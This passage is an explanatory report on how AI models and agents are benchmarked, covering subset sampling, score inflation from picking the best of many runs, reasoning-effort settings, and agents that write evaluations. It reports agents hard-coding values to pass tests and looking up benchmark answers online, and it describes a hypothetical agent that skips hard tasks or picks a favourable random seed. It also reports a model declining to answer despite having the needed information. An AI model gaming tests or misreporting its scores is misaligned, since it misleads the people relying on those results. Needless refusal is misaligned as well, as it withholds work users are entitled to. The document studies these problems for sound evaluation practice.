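Very small samples can be enough when success by luck is practically impossible. Wang gives the example of a model solving an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. Most benchmark tasks are far easier than that, and after the first few successes the ordinary statistics apply again.

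### Ways to choose a subset

The calculations so far assume that tasks are drawn at random. Researchers have tried to do better by choosing tasks that represent the rest of the benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes the main approaches.

The simplest refinement is to draw questions at random within each topic. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions, has sections such as marketing and elementary mathematics. Drawing the same number of questions from each section ensures that marketing doesn't make up half the subset by chance.

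Another approach uses the results of models that have already been run on the whole benchmark. If those models nearly always passed or failed a group of tasks together, one typical task, called an anchor, can represent the group. The new model is run only on the anchors, and each result is weighted by the size of its group.

Item response theory, which comes from the design of human exams, fits a statistical model to past results. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model passes a task is

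1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The number a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. For a model one unit above a task's difficulty, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. After using past results to estimate a and b for every task, a tester can estimate a new model's θ from a few well-chosen tasks and predict its results on the others.

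Maia Polo and colleagues used these ideas to choose 100 MMLU questions, from which they could estimate a recent model's score on all 14,000 to within about two points on average. An estimate from a simple random sample of 100 questions would typically be off by nearly four points.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) fits an item response theory model to 820 reasoning problems, with an extra term for the leniency of each model that grades the answers. One benefit is that unfinished tasks are treated more fairly. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer 2.3% of the time, which pulled its plain average below that of the next setting down. The fitted ability scores put the highest setting ahead again, because they treat those answers as missing and adjust for the difficulty of the remaining tasks. Treating the answers as missing is reasonable if the server failed,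 but too generous if the model ran out of time because it couldn't solve the problem.

### A subset fitted to older models

Anchors and item response theory both assume that the tasks that were hard for old models will also be hard for a new one. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this assumption in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, using 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one experiment they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the old ones. In the other, the methods used results from the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for some of the methods.

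| Method | Similar models, 100 tasks | Stronger models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 100 tasks | Stronger models, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, plain average | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random tasks, fitted prediction | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Weighted anchors | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory with anchors | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Random tasks, corrected prediction | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

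Fitting a prediction to past models' results cut the error by about a third for new models similar to the past ones. For stronger models, the same method was off by more than ten points, and quadrupling the number of tasks barely helped. The error now came mainly from the fit rather than from chance, because the relation between weak models' results on a few tasks and their total scores didn't hold for strong models.

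Only the method in the last row beat the plain average on stronger models. It also predicts results on the tasks the new model hasn't run, but it corrects those predictions using the new model's actual results. Its gain over the average was modest and nearly disappeared at 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that a random sample twice as large beat every method, even for similar models.

Later work has improved the fitted methods. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) picks tasks one at a time, choosing those that are most informative about the total score and overlap least with the tasks already chosen. It reports smaller errors than earlier methods unless there are very few past models to learn from. The method could suit a developer who tests dozens of saved versions of one model during training, but the results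 give less assurance about a newly released model that may be better than any in the records.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, reached a similar conclusion on 70 benchmarks. When they used older models to choose the tasks and newer models to test the choice, random sampling was off by 2.0 points on average, and all the methods that learn from past performance did worse. Most random draws are good, but an occasional one is far off. Because current models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, an unusually easy draw raises all their scores together, so testing more models on it will not reveal the problem.

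Their remedy is to run five other models on a random pool of tasks four times the size of the subset they want, draw 128 candidate subsets from the pool, and keep the one on which the five models' averages are closest to their averages on the whole pool. On ten agent benchmarks, with subsets containing a fifth of the tasks, this lowered the average error from 3.7 points to 3.1. For a single self-evaluation, running the five extra models would probably cost more than running more tasks, but a team that reuses the subset many times might recover the expense.

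### Rankings of agents

A subset that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's score, so it may leave their order unchanged. Ndzomga tested whether this makes small subsets good enough for ranking agents. The study covers eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Most of the evidence on changing scaffolds comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has results for 101 agents on 23 scaffolds. The other seven benchmarks have only two scaffolds each.

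Ndzomga's rule keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed. Under item response theory, a task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent's chance of passing is near one half. Tasks that almost all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Ndzomga tested how well subsets of tasks predict new agents' results by repeatedly hiding some agents, choosing the tasks using the rest, and predicting the hidden agents' full results. He measured the predicted rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. He measured the predicted scores by R², the share of the variation between agents' scores that the predictions explain.

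| Hidden agents | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Later agents, predicted from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents on one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Predicted rankings clearly held up better than predicted scores. On an unfamiliar scaffold, about 90% of pairs of agents came out in the right order. These figures are somewhat high because each uses whichever selection method did best on each benchmark, but averages over all the methods show the same pattern. This is plausibly because a new scaffold can shift all the scores together. If it adds ten points to every agent's score, the predicted scores are wrong but the order is still right.

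The 30–70% rule gave the most reliable rankings overall. On Terminal-Bench it did no better than a typical random subset of the same size. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it achieved a rank correlation of 0.92, while random subsets averaged 0.81, with a low of 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks worked very badly, because agents that all fail get the same score. The rule needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode had only 4 out of 65. It also needs full results from five to ten agents to start, and from about fifteen for the selection to be stable. A big jump in agents' ability can make the selection obsolete, so Ndzomga recommends occasional runs of the full benchmark.

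These results help with leaderboards more than with a model's test of itself. A leaderboard includes weak and strong agents, so most pairs are easy to put in order. The 10% of pairs ranked in the wrong order are probably mostly close ones, and one model at two reasoning settings may be a close pair. An agent that uses the rule should also not present the result as a benchmark score, because the subset leaves out the easiest and hardest tasks. Ndzomga advises reporting only rankings from the subset.

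### When the tested model picks the tasks

Fitted subsets are at least chosen using other models' results. If the tested model picks the tasks, its choice may depend on what it can do, and the standard error no longer describes how far the subset score is likely to be from the full benchmark score.

Suppose the model would pass 60% of all 500 tasks. A fifth of the tasks need software that is awkward to set up, and the model would pass only 30% of those. If an agent skips them to save time, its expected score rises by 7.5 points to 67.5%, even though it did not intend to cheat. Running more of the remaining tasks would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

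A random draw solves this if the user fixes it in advance. Computers make random draws from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the seed and the code can repeat the draw. The user should choose the seed, because an agent that can try several seeds has another way to raise its score. If it runs ten random subsets of 100 tasks and reports the best result, the reported score will be about 6.7 points above its score on the full benchmark on average, even though each draw was fair.

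### The best of many results

The same inflation occurs when someone tries many versions of a system on one set of tasks and keeps the highest-scoring one. The versions might differ in their instructions, sampling parameters or scaffolds.

Suppose 100 variants are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Each variant's score then follows a bell curve around 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The chance that all 100 scores are less than z standard errors above 50% is Φ(z)^100, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Under this formula, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard errors above 50%. It should therefore be about 62.5%, which is 12.5 points above the variant's true level. The table shows how this error grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of tasks.

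| Equally good variants tried | Expected excess on 100 tasks | Expected excess on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 7.2 points |

The winner's ordinary 95% interval runs from about 53% to 72%, which excludes the true value of 50%.

One of the two main assumptions behind the figure of 12.5 points is that the variants' chance errors are independent. In practice, the same tasks are hard for different variants of one system, so their scores rise and fall partly together. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the expected excess is about 10 points. It would be smaller still if the variants gave nearly identical answers.

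The other assumption is that no variant is really better than another. If some are, the search finds real improvements as well as lucky ones. Suppose the variants' true pass rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, as large as the chance error. The highest scorer among 100 variants will then score nearly 18 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. Picking the highest scorer is still sensible, but it is a mistake to report the score used to pick it, because that score overstates its true pass rate.

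A holdout set removes this error. After the search, the user runs the winner once on the held-out tasks. Its luck on the first set does not affect its score on the new tasks, so a winner with a true pass rate of 50% will score 50% on average. The ordinary standard error also applies again. With 500 tasks, a user might search on 300 and hold out 200, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points on the final score. It is best to run the original system on the held-out tasks as well, so that the before-and-after comparison is paired.

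Holdout tasks give less protection each time they are reused. If the holdout result is disappointing and the agent tries another twenty variants, checking each on the same 200 tasks, those tasks have become part of the search. Benchmark designers can help by keeping some tasks private, as Patel and colleagues do with 205 of GIM's 820 problems. Developers' published scores are harder to judge because, as Lambert points out, no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it used to improve its models and which it held out.

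The calculation applies to keep-or-revert loops like MiniMax's. If the loop compares each new score with the best one so far, its best score after 100 useless changes is the highest of about 100 random draws. Three or four of those changes will have set a new record, so the log will look like steady progress.

Such a loop may also stall. Suppose a system with a true level of 50% has a record score of 62.5%. A new variant with a true level of 55% is better, but it will beat the record only about 7% of the time. Rerunning the current version alongside each new one avoids this problem, but it doubles the number of runs and still lets some bad changes through. With a standard error of 4.2 points, a change that makes the system two points worse will look like an improvement about a third of the time. Using more tasks per round would help, and so would requiring a minimum gain before keeping a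 change.

### A precise score on the wrong question

With enough random tasks and an untouched holdout set, a tester can measure a model's pass rate on a benchmark very precisely, but the result may still be a poor guide to anything else. The standard error covers the risk that another draw from Miller's imaginary pool of tasks like those in the benchmark would have been easier or harder. It doesn't cover the difference between that pool and a particular user's work. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a dozen open-source Python projects, so a company whose engineers maintain control software for lifts learns little from knowing a model's score to within one point.

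The benchmark may also fail to measure the skill it is meant to test. Ndzomga cites a review by Zhu and colleagues that found serious faults in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Either an agent could pass tasks without the relevant ability, or the grader gave credit for wrong results. Answer keys contain errors as well. Lambert gives the example of a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The official answer is oganesson, which is probably solid at room temperature and too reactive to count as noble, and which has only ever existed as a few atoms in laboratories. Running more tasks of the same kind will not correct for such faults.

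A score can also reflect faults in the software that runs the model. Lambert describes how three bugs in the software running Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, kept its success rate at calling tools below 20%. Fixing the bugs raised the same model's rate to 99.9%. Before the fix, even a larger test would have underestimated the model's ability.

When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline benchmark scores were very close. According to Lambert, the differences that mattered to users, such as how the models behaved over long tasks, showed up only in use. A user can test for such differences by drawing 50 tasks at random from their own past work. The margin of error would be about 14 points either way, ten times that of a benchmark with 5,000 tasks, but the score would measure how well a model does the work the user needs done.

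## Comparing one model at several reasoning settings

A paired test can show that a model's scores at two reasoning settings differ by more than chance would explain, but not that the extra reasoning caused the difference. A run at a high setting also takes longer, produces more text and may fail more often for technical reasons, and each of these can change the score.

### What a setting changes

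A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A higher setting usually makes it write more of them, but its weights stay the same. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the setting is only a line of text, such as "Reasoning effort: low", that the software puts before the user's question. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that such a line works only if the developer has trained the model to respond to it.

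One way to do that is to charge for length. While training Inkling, Thinking Machines gave it a requested effort between 0 and 1 and adjusted the cost of each token to match. The company hasn't published the formula, but Raschka suggests that the reward looked roughly like this:

reward = correctness − λ(e) × tokens

Here e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the penalty per token, which falls as the effort rises. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward, and each token subtracts 0.0001 at low effort and 0.00001 at high effort (these penalties are invented). Another 4,000 tokens of reasoning then subtract 0.4 at low effort, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 40 percentage points. At high effort, an increase of more than 4 percentage points is enough. The model therefore learns to keep working at high effort when it would stop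 at low effort.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, used token budgets instead. On simple tasks with a checkable answer, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that went over its budget earned −1. A generous budget produced a "max" version of the model, and tighter ones produced "high" and "low" versions. Moonshot trained these three versions separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then trained one model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

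Software outside the model can also limit its reasoning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra can run with a hard limit on reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software ends the reasoning and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. Nvidia prepared it for this by training it on reasoning cut off at random points. Users can also use more compute by asking the same question several times in parallel and taking the majority answer. Raschka treats this as a separate technique, but a product could combine it with a reasoning setting under one label.

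"High" means different things in different models. It is the middle of Kimi K3's three settings, and DeepSeek V4 also has a "max" setting above it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many developers' models, translates "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings stand for.

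A model's reasoning setting changes how much it usually reasons, but does not determine the exact amount for each question. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) includes a small informal test in which Inkling used 2,137 tokens on a bar exam question at high effort and 1,676 at maximum effort.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built a harness that runs many agent benchmarks in a standard way. They used it for 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. According to the abstract, higher reasoning effort surprisingly reduced accuracy in most runs.

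The comparison behind that sentence involved only four models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 ran with no reasoning and with LiteLLM's "high" setting, and OpenAI's o4-mini ran at low and high. Across benchmarks and scaffolds, this gave 36 pairs of scores. In 21 pairs, the score at the higher setting was lower or the same. At least one of the 21 was a tie, with Opus 4.1 solving 54% of the coding tasks at both settings when using the SWE-Agent scaffold.

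This is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. If the setting made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, 21 or more of the 36 would go against the higher setting about 20% of the time. Most scores also came from a single run, because repeat runs would have cost too much, and some of the benchmarks are small. The largest drops were for Claude models on airline customer service tasks and on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. On its 45 tasks, Sonnet 3.7's score fell from 36% to 24% with one scaffold, a loss of five tasks, but rose from 31% to 38% with another.

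The results do count against the assumption that more reasoning reliably helps an agent. In more than half of these tests, the higher setting brought no improvement. The four largest gains all came from o4-mini, the only one of the four models that reasoned at both settings. On CORE-Bench, with the scaffold that helped Sonnet 3.7, its score rose from 16% to 36%.

Kapoor and colleagues do not explain the pattern in their main text, but the practical problems they describe suggest some possible causes. When a developer's server refuses a request because the user has sent too many, some agents fail without reporting the error, and the harness counts a wrong answer. A setting that produces more text may run into such limits more often. The Claude models may also have gained little because an agent already reasons between its actions, even with the separate reasoning step turned off. The data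 include no direct test of either explanation.

All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, and 4,096 tokens is a small allowance for a long task. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models released in late 2026 respond to their own settings.

### What the run logs revealed

The same project searched 1,634 run logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model (here GPT-5) to find behaviour that researchers describe. The logs came from CORE-Bench, SciCode (a scientific programming test) and AssistantBench (a test of web research). In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell how many of those tasks the agent would otherwise have solved. Some of the difference between two reasoning settings may therefore come from obstacles, such as browser crashes,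 that affected one run more than the other.

Some successes were also doubtful. On AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, though they did not always use them. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents hard-coded plausible values to pass the tests. The scores did not reflect how serious a failure was. In the airline benchmark, agents sometimes charged the wrong credit card, which lowered their scores no more than a harmless mistake would have.

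In the logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found a fault in one of the scaffolds. The airline benchmark's official code includes an agent that learns from worked examples, and some of those examples were test tasks. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent before finding this, and they discarded the results.

Agents that checked their own work, such as by writing a test or looking for another source, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The association remained after adjusting for the model and the task. Checking may still help less than this association suggests, because an agent that gets stuck early may never have an answer to check.

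People reviewed samples of the logs Docent flagged and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the behaviour. They did not review unflagged logs in the same way, so nobody knows how many cases Docent missed.

### Eleven models on single questions

Patel and colleagues tested 11 models on their 820 reasoning problems, in 35 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each problem was a single question with a single answer, and every model attempted each one five times. Five models graded the answers, and two of them, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also being tested. The table gives the fitted ability scores.

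| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.06 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.91 | −0.63 | −0.03 | |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.76 | −0.13 | −0.02 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
| GPT-5 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.58 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.47 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.92 | −0.84 | −0.63 | |
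| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.71 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.01 | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.63 |

Most of these scores have a 95% interval of about ±0.05. Opus 4.6 gained 0.62 between the low and medium settings, and a gain of that size would raise a typical score of 50% on an average problem to about 65%.

Every model improved at every step, except for the dip in GPT-5.4's plain average mentioned earlier, from 0.620 to 0.616. The gains usually shrank at higher settings. Eight of the ten models with a low setting improved more from low to medium than from medium to high, and extra-high reasoning added almost nothing to the scores of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4 Pro.

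The kind of problem mattered too. Problems that people had labelled as puzzles, planning or reasoning about time gained roughly twice as much from extra reasoning as those involving web search or chemistry. The same high setting could therefore look essential on a benchmark made of puzzles but a waste of money on one made mostly of factual questions.

These results seem to contradict the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the age of the models isn't enough to explain the difference. Claude Opus 4 came out shortly before Opus 4.1, and it still gained 0.29 between the low and high reasoning settings. Reasoning may help more with a single hard question than with a long series of actions, where an agent can also fail because of a tool or a misread instruction. Or the agent tests may have been too small to detect a moderate gain. Running current agents several times at each setting on a few hundred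 tasks would help decide between these explanations.

### Scores against cost

A comparison between models can avoid effort labels by plotting scores against the tokens used. Thinking Machines did this for Inkling at a range of effort levels, alongside other open-weight models, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Humanity's Last Exam and IFBench, a test of following instructions. It reports that Inkling needed a third as many tokens as Nemotron 3 Ultra for the same score on Terminal-Bench. Comparing the two models at "high" would be less informative, because the result would depend on how each developer chose its labels as well as on how efficient the models are.

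But the finding may depend on the scaffold. Thinking Machines reports 63.8% for Inkling on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at an effort of 0.99, with its own scaffold. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests other developers' models, ran the same benchmark three times at the same effort and got 47.57%. The 16-point gap is larger than many differences between settings. In his notes on Inkling's benchmarks, Raschka warns that small gaps between results from different setups are hard to interpret.

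Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, has plotted scores against price for the three GPT-5.6 models at each reasoning setting. According to Raschka, the curves overlap, so a smaller model at a high setting sometimes matches a larger one at a low setting. He adds that Sol's scores level off at its highest settings while its cost keeps rising.

Hugging Face's informal test had only five image questions, far too few to rank the settings, but it shows how to calculate the extra tokens used per additional correct answer. Inkling answered four questions correctly at medium effort, using 7,180 tokens, and all five at high effort, using 13,815. High effort therefore used 6,635 more tokens for one more correct answer, compared with an average of about 1,800 tokens per correct answer at medium effort. Whether the extra correct answer is worth the money depends on the consequences of a wrong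 one.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose that, with no limit on time or output length, a model would pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks at low reasoning and 66% at high. Several ordinary features of a test could still make the low setting score higher.

Time limits are the simplest. If the model runs out of time on a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise pass at high reasoning, its score falls to 59%. In Patel and colleagues' study, a handful of the high-reasoning configurations did fail about this often, returning nothing usable in 8% to 13% of attempts because of timeouts, server errors and answers cut short.

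A cap on tokens has a similar effect. Inkling got one of Hugging Face's questions wrong at medium effort and right at high effort, but went over the 6,000-token cap on it at maximum effort. Hugging Face counts going over the cap as a failure, so Inkling scores four out of five at both medium and maximum effort. With a higher cap, it might have scored five out of five at maximum effort.

In long tasks, a higher reasoning setting can fill the context. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, the scaffold keeps all its reasoning in the context, and the limit is 256,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning per step, the agent finishes with plenty of room. At 8,000, it reaches the limit after 32 steps, not counting the output of its tools. The run then ends, or the scaffold discards earlier material that the agent may still need. Because this affects only the longest tasks, it can hide the benefit of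 reasoning where a user might most want to see it.

Retries can favour either setting. Low-reasoning runs use less compute, so an agent might repeat every failed task at that setting and not at the other. If one repeat in five succeeds, the low setting's score rises from 60% to 68%. A fair rule is to retry only technical failures, at both settings. Patel and colleagues retried failed requests up to three times and later reran the prompts that had returned errors, but they did not retry wrong answers.

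The scaffold also has to stay the same, and the result may hold only for that scaffold. With reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 did better on one of the two CORE-Bench scaffolds and worse on the other.

Testing each setting on a different sample of tasks adds more chance error to the comparison. With 100 tasks per setting and the same pattern of disagreement as in the earlier paired example, the truly better setting would score lower about 8% of the time if both settings used the same tasks, and about 19% of the time if each had its own random sample.

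The model itself can change between runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that one company had replaced its DeepSeek R1 model but kept the same name. They also found that a service that forwards requests to several providers could send successive requests to copies of a model whose weights are stored at different precision. Lower precision saves memory but can make a model slightly worse. In Patel and colleagues' tests, it lowered the ability score of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 0.17 to 0.09, about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell when its reasoning setting was reduced from medium to low. Alternating between the settings task by task, instead of finishing one before starting the other, spreads such changes evenly over both.

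The software may also fail to apply the setting. When GPT-5 came out, LiteLLM identified reasoning models by their names and didn't recognise GPT-5 as one, so users couldn't set GPT-5's reasoning effort until the library was updated. The agent can easily check for this kind of failure in the run logs. If the average number of reasoning tokens is the same at both settings, both runs probably used the same reasoning effort.

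Some limits are a legitimate part of the test. If an engineer will wait only ten minutes for an answer, the comparison should include a ten-minute limit, and a setting that often exceeds it is worse for that engineer. But it would be a mistake to present that result as evidence about the model's ability to reason. Readers can judge both how well a setting works within the limit and how well the model reasons if the page reports the pass rate, the share of unfinished tasks and the cost for each setting, and its charts include the unfinished runs.

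### Whether a model can choose its own setting

An agent that knew which setting suited each task could save its user from testing them. It would have to predict how much extra reasoning would improve its chance of success, not just the chance itself. If the model would pass a task 95% of the time at either setting, it should use the cheaper one, and the same is true if it would pass only 5% of the time at either. If a right answer is worth $10 and the high setting costs 50 cents more, the high setting is worth using only when it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

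Within a single setting, models do use more tokens on harder problems. Patel and colleagues found that the average number of tokens per problem grew roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. This doesn't require a model to predict the difficulty in advance, because a model that keeps going until it has an answer it accepts will also write more on hard problems.

*E1* (2025) builds on this behaviour. Earlier methods made the user specify a number of tokens, which requires knowing in advance how hard the problem is. *E1* uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to let the user request a relative amount of reasoning instead. After this training, the length of the model's reasoning at maximum effort varies with the difficulty of the problem. The user still chooses the effort, so the method doesn't show whether the model could choose it well.

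Patel and colleagues' results include one small test of a model choosing how much to reason, using Gemini 2.5 Pro's "dynamic" setting. The model scored −0.01 on this setting, close to its 0.01 at high and slightly better than its −0.07 at medium. Its scores hardly differ between settings, though, so even a poor choice would have lowered its score only a little. OpenAI offered an automatic mode for GPT-5 that chose how much reasoning to use. Raschka's impression is that it was "probably more miss than hit", and he could no longer find it in the interface.

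A model can also doubt its answers without good reason. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the information it needed. Thinking Machines tried to improve Inkling's judgement by training it on factual questions where answering raised its expected reward only if it was likely to be right. In later tests, Inkling forecast real-world events about as well as leading closed models. Forecasting elections or prices is a different skill from predicting whether one's own code will pass a test, so those scores don't settle whether Inkling could choose its own effort level.

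In a direct test, the tester would ask the model before each task to estimate its chance of passing at low and at high reasoning, then run both settings on every task and compare the predicted gains with the real ones. The model's choices of setting would also have to beat a simple rule, such as always using medium, at the same total cost. Each task would need several attempts per setting. If a model passes a task half the time at either setting, then with a single attempt at each, it will fail at low and pass at high a quarter of the time, which makes high reasoning look necessary.

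## Tests of agents that design, run and report evaluations

To test its own model, an agent has to choose tasks, write or adapt the code that runs and grades them, and report the results. Researchers have tested agents on each of these jobs, though the agents were usually evaluating another system. Most of these tests measure whether the agent's plan or code works, which is easier to establish than whether its scores are right.

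### From a request to a plan

One-Eval (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a system that turns a plain-language request into a benchmark run. It first sorts the request into fields, such as the subject area and any benchmarks the user named. It then searches a gallery of 77 benchmarks that its developers know will load and run. If too few match, it also searches the public datasets on Hugging Face. In the paper's example, a user wanted to check a model's general knowledge and some light reasoning, and the system proposed MMLU, two other question sets, the arithmetic test GSM8K and MATH-500.

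At this point the user can approve the plan, edit it, rephrase the request or add a private benchmark. A person is probably most useful here, because the later steps can run without errors on the wrong tasks. For example, few people would call the competition problems in MATH-500 light reasoning, but no check on the code would catch that mismatch.

One-Eval then downloads each dataset and works out which part to use and which columns hold the questions and answers. One dataset, TruthfulQA, has no test portion, so the system used the validation portion and recorded the choice. One-Eval chooses its measures by following the user's instructions if there are any, otherwise a language model's recommendation, and default rules if it has neither. After the model under test answers, One-Eval calculates scores and writes a report with an overall profile, an analysis of failures and a table of individual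 cases.

Shen and colleagues gave the system 100 requests and made no corrections. It found at least one suitable benchmark for 99 requests, configured the data correctly for 85, and completed the plan, including the measures, for 84. The median request took 11.4 minutes. The test stopped just before the evaluation, so the 84% success rate covers only planning, not how many runs would have finished or how many reports would have been accurate.

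### Writing the evaluation code

EvalAgent's task is harder because it has no ready-made benchmark to run. It builds an evaluation for an agent from that agent's source code and run logs. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages. EvalAgent plans a few measures, writes test cases, adds recording software to the agent, runs the cases and collects the logs, writes and runs the scoring code, and reports the failures with recommendations. EvalAgent is Claude Code plus what the researchers call evaluation skills: written instructions, code templates and a tool for looking up current software documentation.

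The researchers, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, tested it on 20 agents, including a hotel search assistant, a noughts-and-crosses player and a processor of medical documents. They made one general and one specific request for each agent, which gave 40 cases. Every method that used logs used the same prerecorded ones, so the experiment mainly tested the planning and the scoring code.

An evaluation counted as a success if its code ran on the first attempt and produced meaningful results. Code that ran still counted as a failure if it gave every agent the same score, used invented data, or treated the agent's own answers as the answer key.

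| Method | Success with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, with source code and logs | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Code, source code only | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code, source code and logs | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude Code, source code and logs, planning first | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | 62.5% | 65.0% |

With Sonnet, giving Claude Code the logs cut its success rate from 60% to 35%, mainly because code that has to parse logs can fail in more ways. But the evaluations that used logs were better. When Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two kinds, those with logs won 73% of the time for Haiku and 77% for Sonnet, counting a tie as half a win. Their measures were more relevant, because logs record which tools an agent called and how it recovered from errors. The 60% is probably too high. Zhou and colleagues note that some of the evaluations without logs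 ran on stand-in data, which should have counted as failures under their own definition.

Three experts compared EvalAgent's evaluations with those from the planning-first version, without knowing which was which. They preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons and the other version in 10%, and called the rest ties. They agreed with each other almost perfectly. Opus 4.5, which judged the rest of the study, agreed with the majority of experts on the overall winner in 39 of the 40 cases, but a judge that always chose EvalAgent would also have agreed with them most of the time. Opus matched the experts on which plan was better only half the time. The experts had no known correct scores to compare with, so they could judge which evaluation looked more useful but not which was more accurate.

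Crashes are less dangerous than evaluations that run smoothly but measure the wrong thing, because someone notices a crash. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet came from the same missing function, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. The planning-first version, by contrast, often handled errors so broadly that its code finished and reported zero on every measure. In one case, its plan called for an expert's rating from 1 to 5, but the code only checked for keywords. In another, it graded travel itineraries by searching for 30 action words, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. Among the evaluations Zhou and colleagues examined, 20% of EvalAgent's relied at least partly on keywords, compared with 35% to 75% of those from the simpler methods.

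All the experiments used Claude models. Haiku and Sonnet wrote the evaluations, and Opus judged them. Any preference Opus had for Claude's writing probably didn't favour EvalAgent, since Claude also wrote the evaluations it was compared with. But the results don't show how much the same instructions and templates would help another company's models, or newer Claude models that may need less help.

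*A2Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automated both the choice of tasks and the evaluation code for models that interpret images and video to guide robots. One group of agents sorted 24,519 examples from ten benchmarks into eight skills, then kept up to 500 varied examples for each skill, 3,781 in all. Another agent wrote a function that loads the model and collects its answers. The agent tested the function on sample tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and used any error messages to revise it until it ran. It wrote the scoring function in the same way, inferring the rules from the benchmark's name, description and an example. Its instructions banned code that catches errors, so that a fault would crash the program instead of producing scores of zero.

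This loop ends when the code runs and produces valid numbers, but code with a wrong scoring rule can also do that. The A2Eval team therefore compared the agent's scores for three small models with those from reference software. The overall scores differed by 3.1% on average, so a score of 50 would typically be off by about a point and a half. For single skills, the difference reached 9.5%. These figures may understate the errors, because a right answer marked wrong cancels out a wrong answer marked right when only total scores are compared.

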